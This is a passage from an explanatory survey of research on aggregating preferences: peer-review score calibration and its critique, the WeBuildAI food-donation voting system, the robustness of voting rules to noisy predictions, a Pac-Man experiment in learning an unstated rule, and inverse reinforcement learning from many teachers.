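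*L(p, q) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)*.

The number *p* controls how the errors on one reviewer's papers combine. Errors of 3 and 4 give a loss of 7 if *p* = 1, 5 if *p* = 2, and 4 if *p* is infinite, because then only the largest error counts. The number *q* does the same for the losses of different reviewers.

Nobody knows the right recommendation for a paper, so the values can't be chosen by how well they predict it, as they usually would be. The authors instead use three axioms. Consensus requires that if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function returns it. Efficiency requires that if two papers' recommendations are each sorted from highest to lowest, and the first paper's are at least as high as the second's at every position, the first paper's result is at least as high too. Strategyproofness requires that no reviewer can bring the results closer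 to their own opinion by misreporting it. The axioms cover a simplified case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on the criteria scores, differing only in their recommendations.

Only *p* = *q* = 1 satisfies all three. The loss is then the plain sum of all the errors, and each paper's result is the median of its recommendations (the lower of the two middle values if the number is even). The median satisfies consensus and efficiency. It is also strategyproof, because a reviewer whose score is below the median can move it only by reporting a score above it, which pushes the result further from the reviewer's own score.

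Each of the other choices breaks an axiom:

- If *q* is greater than 1, exaggeration pays. Two reviewers who give a paper 1 and 0 produce a result of 0.5. If the first reports 2 instead, the result is 1, exactly what that reviewer wanted.
- If *q* = 1 and *p* is infinite, consensus fails. Let one reviewer give two papers 0 and 1, and another give them 2 and 1. They agree on the second paper, but after the tie-breaking rule its result is 0.5.
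- If *q* = 1 and *p* lies strictly between 1 and infinity, efficiency fails. For *p* = 2, let three reviewers give two papers (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). By symmetry both papers get 0.21. If the last reviewer lowers the second paper's score to 0.5, the results are 0.12 and 0.15, so the paper with the worse scores comes out ahead.

Noothigattu and his co-authors call the failure of efficiency the most counter-intuitive result in the paper. The choice they recommend also has a practical advantage, since it pools all the reviews and so works without knowing which ones came from the same person.

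They applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 submissions to IJCAI 2017, another artificial intelligence conference. The average reviewer's recommendations differed from the learned function by 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Technical quality and significance had a strong, roughly linear influence. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very bad or excellent. They then ranked the papers by the median of the learned recommendations and selected as many as the conference had accepted. Their list shared 79.2 percent of its papers with the conference's, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been different.

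The authors believe their list is better because it represents the community's opinion, but the overlap cannot establish this. Some of the difference may also come from program chairs looking beyond the scores, and no one would want to remove that kind of bias.

### Use at conferences and a critique

*No Agreement Without Loss* (2023), by Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, reports that the organizers of AAAI 2022 used the method to find reviews with large commensuration bias. A 2022 abstract for the Peer Review Congress describes a deployment in which the conference notified its equivalents of associate editors about inconsistent reviews. The largest discrepancy was 7. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) uses the average of such discrepancies to indicate how subjective evaluations of reviews are, and *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) sorts individual reviews by their discrepancies.

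Barceló and colleagues question whether anyone should use the method in practice. They point out that the median gives a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 the same result, 8, as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. They propose an axiom called consistency, under which a paper with strictly better recommendations must get a strictly better result. Setting *p* and *q* both to 2 satisfies it in the simplified case. The results are then averages, 6.75 and 8.25 in this example. But reviewers can shift an average by exaggerating, and Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous method that satisfies consensus and consistency can also be strategyproof. The 2021 choice gives up consistency, and a conference that worries more about careless reviewers than dishonest ones might reasonably decide against it.

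Their second, more damaging criticism is that real reviewers also disagree about criteria scores, and without the simplifying assumption none of the three axioms holds as originally stated. The method can still satisfy versions of consensus and efficiency that take criteria scores into account, but not strategyproofness. It also becomes discontinuous, so a tiny change in one criteria score can greatly change a result.

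This happens because the learned function cannot give a lower recommendation for higher criteria scores. Suppose there is one criterion, and two reviewers give paper A a score of 6 and recommend 5. A third gives paper B a score of 5.99 and recommends 7. The function cannot return 7 at 5.99 and 5 at 6, so it matches the two reviewers' recommendation and returns 5 for both scores. If the third reviewer raises B's score to 6.01, the conflict disappears and the function returns 7 for that review. If B's other two reviews convert to 5 and 7, its median rises from 5 to 7.

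Conferences that collect whole-number scores do not allow changes this small, and one review usually has less influence in a large dataset. But five criteria on a ten-point scale allow 100,000 combinations of scores, far more than the 9,197 reviews from IJCAI, so some parts of the function must depend on very few reviews. The problem is most serious if a conference replaces reviewers' recommendations with the learned ones, and less serious if an editor only rechecks the reviews with the largest discrepancies.

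Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia said in 2021 that their theorem needs the assumption but that the method can run without it. They do not appear to have published a reply to the critique. Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative that fits a linear function to each reviewer and then combines the functions. It restores continuity, and consistency if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer, but it no longer satisfies consensus. They offer it only as a proof of concept, because the IJCAI data suggest that reviewers do not weigh criteria linearly.

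## Food donations, Pac-Man and learning from several teachers

The axioms in the previous section concern answers that people actually gave. When a learned model predicts those answers instead, some predictions are wrong, and a voting rule that works well on true preferences may work poorly on predicted ones. Noothigattu and his co-authors encountered this problem while designing a system to distribute donated food.

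### Voting on food donations

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh nonprofit that collects surplus food from donors such as grocery stores and school kitchens. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The nonprofit wanted to spread the food more evenly, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so reaching needier recipients could mean longer drives.

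In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved decide how to strike this balance. They recruited 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one): three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The questions described the recipients using eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate, the number of clients and the weeks since the last donation. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions.

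The researchers used these answers to fit a Thurstone–Mosteller model for each participant, with one weight per factor, as in the driverless-car system. These models had far more data than the Moral Machine models. Several participants preferred medium-sized organizations, which a linear model cannot represent, but adding squared terms slightly lowered accuracy. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who compared the two, ten chose the learned model and five their own rule.

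The two methods could give different results for the same person. One employee's comparisons emphasized travel time, while the rule she wrote herself gave more weight to poverty and income. She kept the learned model because it matched what she thought mattered in practice. A more accurate model of her comparisons would not have shown which priorities she really held.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) puts the accuracy of the learned models at roughly 90 percent. But on 50 new questions, Lee and colleagues report an average of 83 percent across the 14 participants with figures, and individual models range from 94 percent down to 56, which is barely better than guessing. For the participant with the 56 percent model, a handwritten rule predicted 80 percent of the answers.

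When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. On average they gave the staff 46 percent of the voting power, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11, so one employee's vote counts for about as much as the votes of eight donors. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients with an explanation of their scores and makes the final choice. The people who eat the food had no vote, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent them.

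To estimate the algorithm's effect on allocations, Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
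| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have given a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm came fairly close to an even spread while also favouring poorer areas. The shorter distance is less certain, because the simulation checked opening hours and whether a recipient took that type of food but left out other constraints on dispatchers. Some of its matches might have failed in practice.

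The team built the tool into software the nonprofit already used, and Kahng and colleagues describe the system as implemented. However, Lee and colleagues call field deployment their next step, and neither paper reports results from live deliveries.

### Which voting rules tolerate wrong predictions

With 23 voters and about five seconds per recommendation, the food system can use every voter's model instead of a summary model. The choice of voting rule therefore matters again. Kahng and colleagues look for rules that are likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

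They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the prediction follows a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less probable with every pair it puts in the wrong order:

*P(predicted ranking) = φᵈ / Z*.

Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, *φ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *φ* is 1/9, the prediction has two neighbouring options in the right order 90 percent of the time, and options further apart more often. Researchers usually apply the Mallows model to voters whose rankings are all noisy versions of a single correct ranking. In this version each voter has their own true ranking, so disagreement between voters does not count as error.

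The Borda count is robust to this noise. If one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's on the true rankings, the chance that the predictions reverse them is at most *εⁿ*, where *n* is the number of voters and *ε* can be any small number. The required gap is larger for a smaller *ε*, and it also depends on which pairs the accuracy figure describes. A model that gets 90 percent of neighbouring pairs right is much better than one that gets 90 percent right only for options 30 places apart. If the figure describes options *κ* places apart, the required gap grows in proportion to *κ* log *κ*.

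Rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency, such as Copeland's, are not robust in this sense. Suppose 55 percent of a large electorate rank a shelter first, a pantry second and eight other organizations below them. The other 45 percent rank the pantry first, then the same eight, and the shelter last. The shelter beats every other option by 55 to 45. If *φ* is 1/9, the predictions swap the shelter and the pantry for a tenth of the first group, who rank them next to each other, but hardly ever for the second group, who rank them nine places apart. The shelter's predicted share against the pantry drops to 49.5 percent. It still beats the other eight, so any majority-consistent rule now puts the pantry first and the shelter second.

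The Borda count puts the pantry first on both the true and the predicted rankings, so it overrules a 55 percent majority even without prediction errors. The theorems compare each rule's output with its output on perfect data, so they do not show that the output on perfect data is right. Kahng and colleagues also caution that the two results are not directly comparable, because one measures the gap between options in Borda points and the other in majorities. Their simulations, with 100 voters and 40 options, tested only the Borda count. At every level of noise, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap in scores grew.

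A later result is less favourable to the Borda count. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) examines how much total welfare a voting rule can lose when people's rankings reflect their values only noisily. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings, and proves the same upper bound on the loss for the Borda count and Copeland's rule. This suggests that the advantage found in 2019 depends on the type of noise and the measure of success, although rules with the same upper bound can still perform differently.

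### Pac-Man and a rule learned from examples

Some preferences are easier to demonstrate than to state. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, producing a policy that specifies an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. The usual version treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and searches for weights whose best policy produces roughly the same feature totals as the demonstrations.

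In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues use this technique to teach a program an unwritten constraint. Noothigattu's eight co-authors, who include Francesca Rossi, Kush Varshney, Nicholas Mattei and Murray Campbell, all worked at IBM. The longer version, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, appeared in September 2018, just after Noothigattu's internship at IBM.

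The researchers tested their approach on the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. Two special dots make the ghosts edible for a short time, and each ghost eaten during that time earns 200 points. The researchers chose "do not eat ghosts" as the constraint, so obeying it means giving up those points.

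One policy learned to maximize the score through ordinary play. It averaged 1,676 points over 100 games, out of a possible 2,170 per game. The other policy learned from 100 demonstrations that avoided eating ghosts. The program that produced them was trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, and it made a random move 3 percent of the time to imitate human error. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a large negative reward for eating ghosts from these demonstrations. A policy trained on the inferred rewards ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts.

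A third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy controls Pac-Man at each step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option yields the most reward in which circumstances. Its only input is the distance to the nearest edible ghost. For each choice, it receives *λ* times the inferred reward plus (1 − *λ*) times the game's reward, and both include an estimate of future rewards. The user sets *λ* between 0, where the score-maximizing policy always plays, and 1, where the constrained policy always does.

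Between these extremes, the orchestrator learned to use the constrained policy while any ghost was edible and the score-maximizing policy the rest of the time. Noothigattu and his IBM co-authors kept the two policies separate, rather than merging the rewards or the sets of demonstrations, so that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. This does not explain why that policy picks a particular move.

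The agent ate many ghosts when *λ* was 0.215 or less and almost none above 0.22. A rough calculation that ignores all later rewards explains most of this jump. Eating a ghost earns 200 points in the game, while the inferred reward for it, after rescaling, is about −930. The two cancel when *λ* is about 0.18. The "constraint" therefore works as a penalty that game points can outweigh. Below the threshold, the agent eats as many ghosts as it can, which is not how most people understand an ethical prohibition.

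The experiment shows that a program can pick up an unstated rule from imperfect examples and apply it only where it matters. But the researchers made the rule easy to find. They gave the learning algorithm four features to explain the demonstrations, and one was the number of ghosts eaten. In most ethical problems, working out which features matter is much of the difficulty. The demonstrations also came from one program with one unambiguous rule, whereas people would follow different versions of it. The researchers list this as future work, along with learning *λ* from demonstrations.

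Later researchers used the game as a test case, calling it "Vegan Pac-Man". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaces the demonstrations with explicit norms, including a duty of benevolence, and gets the same ghost-avoiding behavior. Writing down a rule this simple is the obvious choice. Demonstrations are more useful when nobody can state the rule, a situation Pac-Man does not test. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) also expresses caution about calling the constrained policy "ethical", since the label presumably rests only on not eating ghosts.

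### Several teachers with one goal

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) consider learning from many people's demonstrations at once. They assume there is one correct set of reward weights, *w\**, and that teacher *i* has weights *wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ*, where *ηᵢ* is random noise. Each teacher acts optimally under their own weights. The learner sees one stretch of behaviour from each teacher, and the goal is a policy that performs well under *w\**, which the learner never observes.

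Their proposal is to pool all the demonstrations and run a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that matches the average feature totals. Because rewards are weighted sums of features, two policies with the same totals earn the same reward. The learner therefore does about as well as the average teacher, or equivalently as someone who picks a teacher at random and copies them. To come within *ε* of that benchmark with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

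*n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)*

teachers, each observed for long enough. Here *d* is the number of features, and the discount factor *γ* sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, coming within 1 point on a scale from about −32 to 32 takes some 266,000 teachers. The authors acknowledge that the number may be large and point to the 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine data. But those visitors each answered a few isolated questions, which is much less informative than a record of someone's conduct.

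Copying the average teacher is worthwhile only if the average teacher is good. The authors prove that, in expectation over the noise,

*average teacher's reward ≥ best possible reward − O(d√u + ν√(d/u) + b/√u)*.

The symbol *O* omits constant factors, *u* is the average squared noise per weight, and *ν* and *b* describe how often very large errors occur. If the noise is normally distributed, *ν* and *b* are proportional to its variance, and the shortfall is proportional to its standard deviation, so small errors in the teachers' weights cause only a limited loss. But the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of features, and it does not vanish as more teachers join, because each teacher's behavior is still imperfect when judged by *w\**.

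In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the average teacher, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a problem with three actions, one of which is better than the others, but noise leads exactly a third of the teachers to prefer each one. Rearranging the features gives different correct weights that produce the same three-way split but make a different action best. Since the data are identical, no algorithm can determine which action to choose. The authors say the result surprised them and that they had spent considerable effort trying to prove the opposite.

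When the data identify the best action, a learner can sometimes find it even if most teachers miss it. Noothigattu and his coauthors show this for problems with a single state, where the teacher faces the same choice every time and earlier actions don't affect later ones. Suppose there are two features with correct weights (1, 1) and three actions with features (1, 1), (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2). The first action, which balances the features, is worth 2, and the others are worth 1.5 each. If each teacher's weights differ from the correct ones by normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, many teachers overvalue one feature and choose the action that specializes in it. About 22 percent choose the balanced action and 39 percent choose each of the others, so a plurality vote would not select the best action.

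The paper's algorithm instead looks for weights that would produce these percentages once noise is added. If there are enough features and they are not redundant, the search has no false optima. The algorithm can then check whether other weights fit equally well but favour a different action, in which case the best action cannot be identified. In simulations with 500 teachers, it found the best action every time over a wide range of settings, including some in which that action was not the most popular. It must be given the noise distribution, and Noothigattu and his co-authors know of no way to extend the result directly to problems with many states.

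### When teachers truly disagree

All the results after the one on matching the average teacher assume that the teachers share a goal. To defend that assumption, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia borrow an analogy that the philosopher John Rawls drew from linguistics. Fluent speakers share a grammar but make slips when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly. The analogy describes careless mistakes well but is a poor description of the food-donation project, where, after several sessions of reflection, employees gave travel time more weight than most other participants did.

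In the earlier example of two blocs, one caring only about pedestrians and the other only about passengers, nobody holds the average of their weights. One could label each person's distance from this average as noise, but the bound on the shortfall requires the errors in the two weights to be independent, and here they would always go in opposite directions. The learner could still match the average behaviour, since that theorem holds for any collection of weights, but there would be no common goal by which to call the behaviour good. The paper warns that a policy learned from widely divergent teachers may be incoherent. Its ethics statement adds that even like-minded teachers can lead a system astray if they share bad values, so the choice of teachers needs care.

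Earlier researchers handled mixed goals by clustering demonstrations and inferring a separate reward for each cluster. That would separate the two groups, but someone would still have to choose between their policies. Noothigattu and his co-authors suggest incorporating social choice into the method and leave the details to future work.
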